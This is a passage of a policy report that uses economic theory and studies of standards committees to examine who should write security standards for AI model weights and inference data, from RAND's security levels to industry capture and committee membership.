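# Who should write technical security standards for AI model weights and inference data

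## What has to be protected, and how a security standard is written

A technical security standard is a published document that specifies which protections a system must have. Banks, power companies and hospitals have worked under such standards for years. The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have so far relied mostly on general computer-security standards and their own policies, and people have only recently begun to write standards specifically for AI systems. It is still an open question who should write them. Candidates include experts with no stake in the companies, panels of the companies themselves, government agencies, and mixtures of these. The choice is hard because the firms that would have to pay for the protections hold much of the relevant knowledge.

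### Two assets and who gets hurt

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them gradually until the model's output becomes useful, and the largest models have terabytes of weights. To use the model, a program turns the user's text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation in the United States, studied how developers could protect weights from theft. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the layers, but RAND considered it harder to keep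 secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer loses its investment, or at least its lead. The theft also puts the public at risk. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for abuse, block dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy, and no one can recall the copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

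Weights are easier to defend in one respect, because they are a single, identifiable object that is too large for anyone to memorise. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a brief conversation.

Inference data is everything that passes through a model in use: the prompts people type, the model's answers, the intermediate values in the machine's memory, and the logs the company keeps afterwards. People paste contracts, symptoms and unreleased source code into chatbots. If someone steals this data, the developer suffers embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, but the main loss falls on users, who had no say in how the company protected it. Inference data also needs protection from more parties than weights do. The developer defends the weights, but a user may want to keep prompts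 from the developer, its staff and its cloud provider. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has noted that people who run a model themselves need not share their data with its developer, which can matter in health care and finance, though monitoring for misuse then becomes harder.

Protecting weights can conflict with protecting inference data. RAND's recommendations for protecting weights include automatic and manual monitoring of suspicious queries, which involves reading prompts, a form of inference data. Deleting logs is the easiest way to protect the users in them, but a security team tracing an intruder wants to keep them as long as possible.

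A document may also cover inference data without addressing risks to users. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, lists a model's inputs and outputs among the assets to protect. The dangers it lists are that an attacker could use the inputs to poison the model and that a rival could use the outputs to reproduce it, both of which would harm the developer. That focus is reasonable for a draft about models that a company trains and runs on its own isolated network, but a public chatbot would need a different list of dangers.

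### Stored, in transit, in use

Data can be stored on a disk, sent across a network, or held in the memory of a machine that is working on it. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and it works well for data on a disk. Someone who copies an encrypted weight file can't read it without the key, so the company can guard a key of perhaps 32 bytes instead of terabytes of data, and can keep that key in a separate, closely watched system. Encryption works about as well for data crossing a network, because the sender and receiver agree on a key and anyone who taps the cable between them can't read the data.

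Ordinary encryption protects weights and prompts only until the model has to use them. Each layer of a model takes a list of numbers *x*, computes something like *Wx + b*, where *W* and *b* are weights, and applies a simple function to the result. If *W* is still encrypted, the result is meaningless, so the machine has to decrypt the weights and the prompt before it can run the model. Both then stay readable in memory while the model runs, which for a popular service means around the clock. A dishonest administrator, malware with an administrator's rights, or a technician with probes on the hardware may be able to read them there. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted data, but these slow each operation too much to be practical for models of this size.

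Hardware makers offer confidential computing, in which the processor sets aside a protected area and decrypts data only inside it, so that the operating system and the people who run the machine should be unable to read the contents. A remote party cannot see whether a machine works this way, so the scheme needs attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. In outline, the chip carries a secret signing key from the factory. When software loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint together with a random number that the remote party has just sent, which stops anyone from replaying an old answer. The remote party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects, and sends secret data only if both checks pass. For weights, the remote party is the developer,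 who releases the decryption key only to machines that pass. For inference data, it is the user's device, which might send a prompt only to a server whose software keeps no logs.

The user must now trust the chip's maker and the program's author instead of the machine's operator. Attestation identifies the program, but somebody has to read the code to check whether the program is safe.

RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights, although RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, found chipmakers building it into new AI processors but nobody running it at the scale that the largest models need. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders from industry, government and civil society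 to rank the field's tasks by importance, and confidential computing came fourth. If a standard required it, the drafters would have to decide which hardware qualifies, which attacks it must withstand, and when the requirement takes effect, and somebody would gain financially from each decision.

### Standards, guidelines and regulations

Mitch and colleagues use the definition of a standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC: a document for repeated use, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. A guideline is only a recommendation, while a regulation is law, and a firm that ignores it risks a penalty. A voluntary standard becomes binding, with no change to its text, as soon as a statute or contract refers to it. The US Department of Defense, for instance, imposes cybersecurity standards on its suppliers through a contract clause. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan,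 Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop at which speakers explained that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, does not try to write novel standards and relies on the work of consensus bodies. The wording a voluntary panel agrees on, including its concessions, may therefore become law.

The best-known text on securing model weights is a guideline from RAND. RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and stated that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Each level includes the controls (individual required protections) of the levels below it.

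| Level | Attackers it should stop | A control that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | An access log for sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | All keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, when available |
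| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

To build the scale, RAND's team listed 38 ways to steal weights, asked experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, and used the answers to assign countermeasures to levels. The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most. RAND believed that nobody could reach SL5 at the time.

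The scale also shows the two main ways to word a requirement. A prescriptive requirement specifies how to build the protection, as when SL2 requires every key to be kept in a key management system. An outcome-based requirement specifies only the result, as when the definition of SL3 requires a system that can probably withstand a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee. Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in several American industries and found a trade-off. Prescriptive rules are easy to audit and make practice uniform, but firms may comply without thinking any further about security. Outcome-based rules suit varied sites. A fence makes sense around a chemical plant, but on an open university campus with one dangerous laboratory, locks on the building would do more. However, someone has to judge whether the result is good enough, which takes skilled inspectors and leaves room for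 argument. Many regimes mix the two approaches or scale the requirements to the risk each firm poses.

Drafters also have a stake in this choice. A firm that wants to keep costs down has reason to prefer outcome wording, which lets it choose the measure itself. A firm that already has or sells a particular safeguard has reason to want the standard to prescribe it.

Whoever drafts the standard will have little existing text to work from for some controls. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five established security documents and found no explicit standard for several of the measures, including monitoring staff who work with the weights and simulating weight theft as a test.

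### From scope to revision

Drafters first decide which assets, firms and attackers a standard covers. The threat model, which states the attackers and attacks that are included and those that are left out, probably affects the final cost more than any later clause. RAND's SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. This is reasonable, since defending against one's own employees is expensive and SL3 covers it, but a firm that could choose its level would save a good deal by stopping at SL2. Thresholds work in a similar way. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, each organisation designates the level of capability above which a model needs full protection. A drafter with something to lose can avoid a safeguard most easily at this early stage, because nobody has to argue against a safeguard for an attack that is out of scope.

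Someone then has to choose the committee's members. Of RAND's 32 interviewees, 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies, and the study probably needed them because few other people have guarded systems like theirs. Committee work also favours these companies because they can pay an engineer to spend months on it, while a university researcher or a small company often cannot. Companies that audit AI developers can have an interest in the standard too. *AI Security Priorities* recommends wider security standards and new audit protocols, and discloses that both could enlarge the market for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI developers' security and employs three of the paper's authors. RAND asked the paper's outside reviewers to check the method and conclusions for signs of that interest.

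Drafting a standard often means filling in blanks. *COSAiS Use Cases*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes how to write an overlay, which is a set of additions and changes to an existing catalogue of controls. Drafters select controls from the catalogue, modify them for the system at hand, add guidance, and supply values that the catalogue leaves open. Those values can be contentious. One might be the number of people who may have access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a figure in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Whoever proposes the first number has an advantage, because the rest of the committee then argues up or down from it.

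Most routes then open the draft to comment. Anyone may comment, but those who do tend to have a legal department. At OSHA, a rule passes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years. Industry associations may file a consensus opinion there without naming the firms behind it. Speakers at Narayanan and colleagues' workshop saw merit in this because firms share more when they do not fear liability. But it also means that outsiders cannot learn from the docket which company asked for a change.

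The voting rule matters at the approval stage. If a body needs consensus, one determined firm can hold up a text until the others soften it. Under majority voting, a bloc of firms with similar interests can outvote everyone else. An agency that decides alone avoids both problems but exposes itself to lobbying and to pressure from other parts of its government.

Revision gets the least attention, although a sound standard can become ineffective if nobody updates it. Mitch and colleagues cite an outside review which found that the US Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and that some plants no longer found it relevant. A firm that has built everything to the old version benefits from delay. Moving too quickly also has risks. NIST is trying out quick "zero drafts" for AI standards, and Mitch and colleagues warn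 that such early drafts may leave out some points of view or lock in a method before anyone knows which is best.

The steps are much the same everywhere, and the routes differ in who carries them out.

| Route | Who writes the text | Who approves it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Agency staff, with public input | The agency | NIST's overlays for AI systems |
| Open competition | Rival teams, whose designs anyone may attack | The organiser | AES, a widely used cipher |
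| Voluntary technical body | Whoever joins and does the work | The participants, by consensus | TLS, which secures web traffic |
| Industry consortium | Representatives of the member firms | The consortium | Rules for payment-card data |
| Industry draft with regulator's approval | An industry body | A regulator, which can make it binding | Rules for the US power grid |
| Appointed experts | Specialists chosen by a government or institute | Whoever appointed them | RAND's levels come close, as a guideline |
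| Non-profit task force | Core staff with outside volunteers | The task force | The SL5 draft |

The labels are a limited guide to who influences a standard. The SL5 task force is a non-profit organisation, but its technical track of about 100 people includes security engineers from the AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. An agency that writes in its own name may take most of its wording from industry comments, so one has to check who proposed each sentence to know who shaped the standard.

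### When influence becomes capture

Standards capture occurs when a standard's content shifts towards its drafters' interests and away from its purpose. Showing capture first requires a difference in content, such as a change between two drafts, a gap between two bodies' standards for the same problem, or a protection that outside specialists requested but the final text lacks. It also requires evidence linking that difference to the drafters, which could come from minutes, marked-up drafts, a voting record, or a comparison in which the membership changed and little else did. Finally, the difference must cause harm, either by lowering protection or by shutting out rivals.

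Rivals belong in the definition because capture can make a standard stricter. Mitch and colleagues point out that very demanding security rules may favour rich companies and keep smaller ones out of the market. A panel of large developers could write a standard that requires isolated networks and guarded buildings, even if a cheaper design would protect weights at least as well and no newcomer could afford to comply.

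Industry influence alone does not meet the test for capture. RAND's SL4 calls for confidential computing "when available". That qualification had a sound technical reason, because the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024, even though it could look like a loophole that the companies obtained. The same words would be evidence of capture in a later standard if suitable hardware was already on sale and minutes showed that the developers who would have to buy it had insisted on the wording.

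Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, which calls for an elite external team to attack the system at SL3 and above. That requirement is in his firm's interest. But outside testing is common advice in security and serves the document's purpose, so the overlap is only a reason to look more closely. Firms can also improve a standard. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that developers may know which measures give the most security for the money, and that a harder control does not always give a better result.

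Capture is easier to detect with this test in open standards bodies than in closed ones. Critics can examine the drafts and mailing list that an open committee publishes, but they see only the finished text from a panel that meets in private. A lack of documented capture in a closed process is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

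## What economic theory predicts when firms write their own security rules

The minutes and marked-up drafts that could reveal capture are often unavailable, so it helps to know what a self-interested drafter would want. Economists have studied this question for about half a century, mostly by looking at other industries.

### Harm that falls on other people

A company deciding how much to spend on guarding its weights compares the cost with its own expected loss from theft. If thieves use the stolen model for fraud or to attack a hospital, much of the damage falls on people who have no dealings with the company, which economists call an externality. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warned that such externalities may lead private firms to underinvest in security. It called this underinvestment rational,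 which means that even a competent and honest firm would underinvest.

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) is the usual starting point for working out how much a firm will spend on security. In its model, an attack on a firm's information comes with probability *t*, succeeds with probability *v* if the firm spends nothing more on security, and costs the firm λ if it succeeds. The potential loss is *L = tλ*. Spending *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S(z, v)*. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and no finite sum brings the chance to zero. The firm picks the *z* that minimises *S(z, v)L + z*, so it stops when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

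For two broad classes of the breach probability function *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss *vL* on security, and usually much less. They also found that a firm may do best to spend little on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it costs too much. An AI company could likewise conclude that defending against the most capable state attackers costs too much, and it could be right if it counts only its own costs and losses.

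Suppose the chance of a successful theft is 0.5/(0.02*z* + 1), where *z* is the company's security spending in millions of dollars. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured this curve for model weights. The first $50 million cuts the risk from 50% to 25%, and halving it again takes another $100 million. If an attack is certain and a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the company minimises its expected loss plus its security spending, 500/(0.02*z* + 1) + *z*. Setting the derivative to zero gives (0.02*z* + 1)² = 10, so the company spends about $108 million and leaves a 15.8% risk of theft.

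Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2015) extended the model by adding outsiders' losses to the firm's. If the theft would do $10 billion of harm in total, of which the company bears $1 billion, the condition becomes (0.02*z* + 1)² = 100. The right spending is then $450 million, and the remaining risk is 5%. Gordon and colleagues showed that, for the same kinds of curve, outside harm raises the right spending by at most 37% of the expected outside loss. Here the expected outside loss is $4.5 billion, so the limit is about $1.7 billion, and the actual rise is $342 million.

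Increasing security spending from $108 million to $450 million would raise the company's own expected cost, counting both security and theft, from $266 million to $500 million. It would cut everyone else's expected loss from about $1.42 billion to $450 million. A panel of such companies would therefore tend to write a standard that costs about $108 million to meet and requires nothing its members don't already do. The panel might set the standard somewhat higher if a theft at one company would hurt the others, say by provoking a harsh law, but it would have no financial reason to count the rest of the outside harm.

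The same curve gives a worse result for inference data. If a leak of prompts would cost the company $100 million in lawsuits and lost business and cost its users $900 million, the company does best by spending nothing extra, which leaves the risk at 50%. Counting the users' losses as well brings the best extra spending back to $108 million. We should therefore expect an industry panel to protect weights better than prompts, because the company owns the weights and would bear much of the loss if they were stolen.

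Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. It treats a risky loss as equivalent to its average, which makes little sense when the loss could be catastrophic. Theft of a dangerous AI model would fall under that exclusion, and the right spending would probably be higher than the formula gives. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, however much harm the theft does. Some controls can't be bought in part. If an isolated network cost $450 million and eliminated an expected loss of $500 million, it would be worth buying even at 90% of that loss. The 37% limit assumes that risk falls smoothly as spending rises, and it shouldn't go into a regulation.

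### A drafter who knows more than the regulator

A regulator who knew the curve could require the $450 million programme. In practice, the companies know far more than the regulator about which controls work and what they cost, and the regulator has to get this information from the companies, which would pay for whatever it requires.

Crawford and Sobel analysed this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) for any informed adviser and uninformed decision-maker. In the simplest version of their model, the right strictness of a standard is a number θ between 0 and 1. The industry drafter knows θ, while the regulator considers every value equally likely. If the standard is set at *y*, the regulator's loss is (*y* − θ)². The drafter prefers a standard laxer by a bias *b*, so its loss is (*y* − (θ − *b*))². Both sides know *b*.

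The regulator cannot correct for the drafter's bias by adding *b* to whatever the drafter recommends. A drafter who foresees the correction will recommend something laxer still, the regulator will correct for that too, and exact figures soon become uninformative. Crawford and Sobel proved that the drafter can convey only rough information, in effect reporting which of a few bands θ lies in, and that the number of bands falls as the bias grows.

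With *b* = 0.05 there are at most three bands: 0 to 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87, and 0.87 to 1. The regulator picks the middle of the reported band, and the average squared error is about 0.016. The bands are narrowest at the strict end. A company that calls for very strict protection is speaking against its interest, so the regulator can take it fairly literally. The regulator learns little from a company that says light rules are enough.

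The regulator could also let the drafter decide. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that delegating beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. With *b* = 0.05, the drafter sets every standard 0.05 too low, and the regulator's loss is 0.05² = 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss from advice. A regulator who decides alone always picks 0.5 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083. Unrestricted delegation is worse than deciding alone once *b* exceeds about 0.29.

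A regulator can delegate the drafting of a standard but limit the drafter's choices. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, worked out the best binding rule in this setting. For a drafter who prefers lax standards, the rule is a floor that allows any strictness of at least *b*. The table gives the regulator's average loss for three illustrative biases.

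| Who decides | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.20 | *b* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, after industry advice | 0.016 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Industry drafter, freely | 0.0025 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Industry drafter, above a floor | 0.0023 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Regulator alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The floor matters a great deal if the drafter is biased, but hardly at all if it is nearly honest. With a floor, letting industry draft the rules is better than deciding alone until the bias *b* reaches 0.5. In practice, a legislature might set a minimum, such as a ban on storing unencrypted weights, and leave the rest to a panel.

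Dessein found that keeping a veto over the drafter's choice typically makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict between their interests is extreme. This is likely because a drafter who fears rejection writes to win approval and puts less of what it knows into the text. Dessein also found that handing the decision to an intermediary is sometimes best, which is relevant to panels with a chair from outside the industry.

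### An expert without the bias

A third candidate is an independent expert who wants the right standard but misjudges it. If the expert's errors average zero and have variance *e*, the regulator's loss from letting the expert decide is *e*. The regulator does better with the expert than with an industry drafter who decides freely when *e* is below *b*², meaning that the expert's typical error is smaller than the industry's bias. This is demanding when *b* = 0.05, because the expert must typically come within about 0.05 of the right standard, but a much rougher judgement is good enough when *b* = 0.20.

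Adding members improves a group of experts more than a group of company representatives, because averaging reduces independent errors but not a shared bias. If each expert has an error variance of 0.01 and their errors are independent, averaging five experts' views lowers the variance to 0.002. The group is then more accurate than a drafter with a bias of 0.05, which alone adds 0.0025 to the mean squared error. If ten company representatives all want a laxer standard, averaging their views still produces a laxer standard. But experts read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so their errors are correlated and averaging their views reduces the variance by less.

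The squared loss is also the same whether a standard is too weak or too strict by a given amount. Suppose weakness does ten times the damage. The industry drafter always errs on the weak side, so its loss rises tenfold. The expert errs on each side about equally, so the expert's loss rises by a factor of 5.5. The expert now does better than the industry drafter with an error variance of up to 1.8*b*², and could do better still by deliberately leaning towards caution.

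Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that a decision-maker can even prefer a less informed agent, or "amateur", to a better informed one with the same bias. The result holds when the bias is intermediate and the number of possible situations is limited. A biased drafter can use some of what it knows to get its own way.

### Who organises, and against whom

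The models so far don't explain why a regulator would accept a bad standard. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave the best-known answer, which is that an industry usually acquires its regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. A few firms each have a lot at stake and can easily organise, while the public loses more in total but little per person. In the $10 billion example, the weak standard saves the company $234 million and costs everyone else $973 million. Spread over 100 million people, that is under $10 each, which is too little for anyone to spend years attending committee meetings.

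Stigler tested the idea on a technical rule, the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with the railways for freight. He found that limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and lower where the railways' hauls were short, because trucks competed most directly on short hauls. The railways had an interest in stricter limits there because the limits applied to their competitors and not to them.

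Economic theory also predicts that a dominant firm may write a strict standard rather than a lax one. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it hurts competitors enough for the market price to rise by more than those costs. If a security programme cost $450 million a year whatever the size of the company, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend a little over 2% of it on the programme, and one with $500 million would spend 90%. A rule requiring developers to keep their weights secret would go further and close down every business that publishes its weights.

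Incumbents can thus have reason to write either lax or strict rules, depending on who already complies. The theory predicts that they will resist a control that all of them would have to buy and welcome one that they already have and newcomers lack. It also predicts that they will prefer fixed costs, such as guarded buildings, to costs that grow with each customer served. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the sign of *b* changes from clause to clause. A legislated minimum can't correct a clause that is stricter than its purpose requires, so a regulator would also need to ask whether a cheaper design gives the same protection.

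### Agreement by exhaustion

The analysis so far has treated the drafter as a single person, but the members of a real panel disagree. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2012) models consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Two firms each back their own proposal, and each knows privately how good its own proposal is. They can't compromise, and neither can pay the other to concede. The firm with the better proposal gains more from seeing it adopted, so it holds out longer. Delay therefore favors the better proposal, but it leaves the industry without a standard in the meantime.

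In the textbook model of a standards deadlock, both sides know the stakes. Suppose two companies want different formats for attestation, winning is worth $60 million more than losing, and each month without a standard costs each company $5 million. Each company then has about a one-in-twelve chance of giving in each month, and the deadlock lasts six months on average. Over those six months the companies waste a combined $60 million, as much as the prize itself. Doubling the prize doubles the average wait, which is consistent with Simcoe's data on internet standards.

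Farrell and Simcoe found that immediately picking a proposal at random can work better than letting firms hold out for their own proposals, though sometimes holding out works better. Letting a neutral participant break deadlocks can improve on both, even if that person knows nothing about the proposals' quality. An independent expert can therefore help a panel despite knowing less than the engineers, because the expert has no stake in who wins. Reducing the firms' stakes, for example by requiring them to license patents cheaply, also shortens the delay.

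With security standards, a firm may also prefer to have no standard at all. Such a firm loses nothing by waiting, so it can hold out until the others give way or go ahead without it.

### How well the assumptions hold

Dessein's comparison assumes that everybody knows the drafter's bias, but a regulator does not know how far AI companies' wishes depart from the public's, and companies may differ from one another. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes earlier work by Morgan and Stocken on an adviser whose bias is uncertain. In that work, an adviser who shares the decision-maker's aims can be fully believed in some cases, where the advice runs against what a biased adviser would want. *Noisy talk* also summarises models in which lying itself makes the adviser worse off or some listeners are credulous, and advisers convey more of the truth in those as well. Lying to a regulator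 can damage an engineer's reputation and can be a crime. A regulator can also test some claims, such as how much confidential computing slows a model, rather than take anyone's word for them.

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) provides supporting experimental evidence. Participants played managers and workers who chose among three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations applied. In three situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The manager could either decide after hearing a message from the worker or let the worker choose, with or without ruling out some projects. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they conflicted, so advice carried more information than standard theory predicted. Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits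 when conflict was likelier, as theory predicts, but their choice between delegating and asking for advice showed no significant steady relationship with the degree of conflict. Lying is more tempting on a committee with billions at stake than in a laboratory game, but the sixfold advantage of delegation over advice in the example at *b* = 0.05 is still probably too large.

Who writes the standard may also affect what gets studied. In the model of Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert chooses which facts to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns what serves the expert. One who must persuade somebody else knows that self-serving research will be discounted, and in some cases therefore learns things equally useful to both. In those cases, the other party does better by taking the expert's advice than by delegating the decision. A company writing its own standard might study which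 controls disrupt its researchers least, while one that must convince a sceptical agency has more reason to study how thieves would get in.

The unbiased expert is an idealisation too. Experts depend on funders, and some run consultancies or hope to work for the companies. Others are convinced that AI threatens humanity, or that the threat is exaggerated, and would tilt a standard that way without being paid. If the expert's own bias is *c*, the regulator's loss is *e + c*², and the expert is the better choice only when this is below *b*². With an industry bias of 0.20, an expert with a bias of 0.10 and a typical error of 0.10 still halves the regulator's loss. With an industry bias of 0.10, the same expert is the worse choice.

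*e* is the hardest quantity to estimate. An outsider may not know that a control would stop engineers from repairing a failed training run at night. But intelligence agencies know more than companies about what state attackers can do, and hardware researchers know more about how to break a chip. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that advice can beat delegation when the informed party has only part of the relevant information or the decision-maker has information of its own. RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest security levels, so *e* may be largest where a mistake would do the most harm.

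### What data could check

These models cannot determine how large *b* or *e* is for AI companies. But they predict patterns in the standards that different groups write, and some of those patterns can be observed.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Industry panels mostly require what their members already do | Standards that oblige most members to buy new protections, with no law pressing them |
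| Industry standards guard weights better than users' prompts and logs | Equally demanding rules for both |
| Rules are strict where incumbents already comply and newcomers do not | Strictness unrelated to members' existing practice |
| Adding company members moves a text towards the companies' wishes | Similar texts from panels with different members |
| Consensus takes longer as the money at stake grows | Delays that depend only on technical difficulty |
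| Outside experts make more practical mistakes, in scattered directions | Expert drafts that are as workable as industry drafts, or that all err the same way |

The prediction about membership is central to choosing who should draft the standards, but it is hard to test. Companies send more people to a committee when its decision matters to them, and such committees may be slower and more contentious regardless of who sits on them. A fair test needs a change in membership that had little to do with the question the committee was deciding.

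## Statistical studies of committee members and what their committees decide

Few researchers have had such a change to work with. Most have compared committees that already differed in subject, stakes and members, and then tried to allow for the other differences. Some count presence, meaning who has a seat. Others measure influence, meaning whose proposals and objections fare better than other people's. Only a few have asked about changed content, meaning whether a different panel would have written a different text, although capture requires both changed content and harm. A company can hold half the seats and get little of what it wants, or send one engineer whose first draft survives almost intact.

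### Seats on the European AI committee

The best figures on who sits on AI standards committees cover JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission asked the two bodies to write standards that spell them out, including one on cybersecurity. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

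CEN and CENELEC publish no list of members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attends. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the 143, while most European companies had one.

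The full committee has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. If the total is 300 and all 143 are members, companies and consultancies could hold anywhere from 26% to 78% of the places, depending on who the other 157 are. People who advertise committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical of the other members.

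In a written reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and said that highly technical standards should take industry's input into account. It added that civil society clearly had more experts there than in other areas of safety regulation. But the Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its digital department held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It therefore probably based its statement about the industry majority on an impression rather than a count.

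Some participants described how committee seats might give companies influence. A company with branches in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. Consultants need not declare who pays them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, said drafting often starts from an empty page, so companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as the first text. These accounts are plausible, but they are recollections, mostly from critics of the process, and none includes an example of a clause that changed as a result.

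A company majority would also need the European Commission to accept its text. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard that falls short of the law, although it says it is not otherwise allowed to interfere in the technical content. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025.

Firms with similar numbers of seats may also differ in how well prepared they are. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed firms in several countries for *The New Global Rulers* (2011), a book on private international standard-setting. They argued that European firms often did better than American ones on product standards because Europe's national standards bodies passed on information early and presented a single position abroad. Surveys like this depend on firms' own accounts of their influence, which firms may misjudge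 or have reason to play down.

### Whose proposals succeed

Researchers have used email announcements to help measure influence at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the voluntary body that writes many of the standards the internet runs on. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, which announced each new one by email. When unusually many drafts arrived, the announcements replaced individual authors' names with "et al." This came close to hiding names at random, because the number of other drafts arriving at the same time has little to do with a draft's quality.

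In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack compared how hiding the names of prominent and obscure authors in the announcements affected their drafts. If readers had judged the drafts only on content, hiding a name would have made no difference. In a 2009 version of the study, they estimated that names explained up to two-thirds of the gap in publication rates between high-status and low-status authors. They raised this to three-quarters in the version published in 2011. The effect disappeared among proposals that had already passed a screening and received more scrutiny than usual.

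This is good evidence that a committee short of time relies on reputation. It is weaker evidence about companies, because having status is not the same as having a powerful employer. We also can't tell from publication whether the text got better or worse. An unknown hardware researcher has a better chance against a famous laboratory's security team if an AI security panel reviews every proposal in full, or withholds the authors' names during a first reading.

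Firms can also build influence outside the committee. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, studied 3GPP, the international organisation that writes technical specifications for mobile networks. She used panel data, which follow the same firms over time, to relate their membership of outside technical consortia to their work inside 3GPP. In a working-paper version, she reported that membership significantly increased firms' contributions to new specifications. Firms that had become central in the committees could then shape the outcome further through change requests, which are proposals to amend a specification.

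A firm with a lot to gain from mobile standards would probably join more consortia and also write more proposals, so joining consortia need not cause firms to write more proposals. Writing proposals could also lead firms to join consortia. Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, found that firms contribute to standards partly to improve their position in the network of cooperating companies. Even so, if AI developers agreed on a position in a private forum before a committee met, the committee's minutes would show only broad agreement among apparently separate members.

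### Money and delay

Economic models of consensus predict that committees take longer when members have more money at stake. In a 2010 draft of his 2012 article *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe tested this on 2,601 proposals submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. The internet became a commercial network in those years, and the private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about 50% to over 80%. For each working group, he calculated the share of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio".

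Simply comparing this share with delay would be misleading, because commercial groups may also have harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore used a second type of IETF document as a comparison. Working groups also publish informational and experimental papers, which go through the same process as standards but carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If technical difficulty or slow chairmen caused the delays, both types of document should take longer as the commercial share rises.

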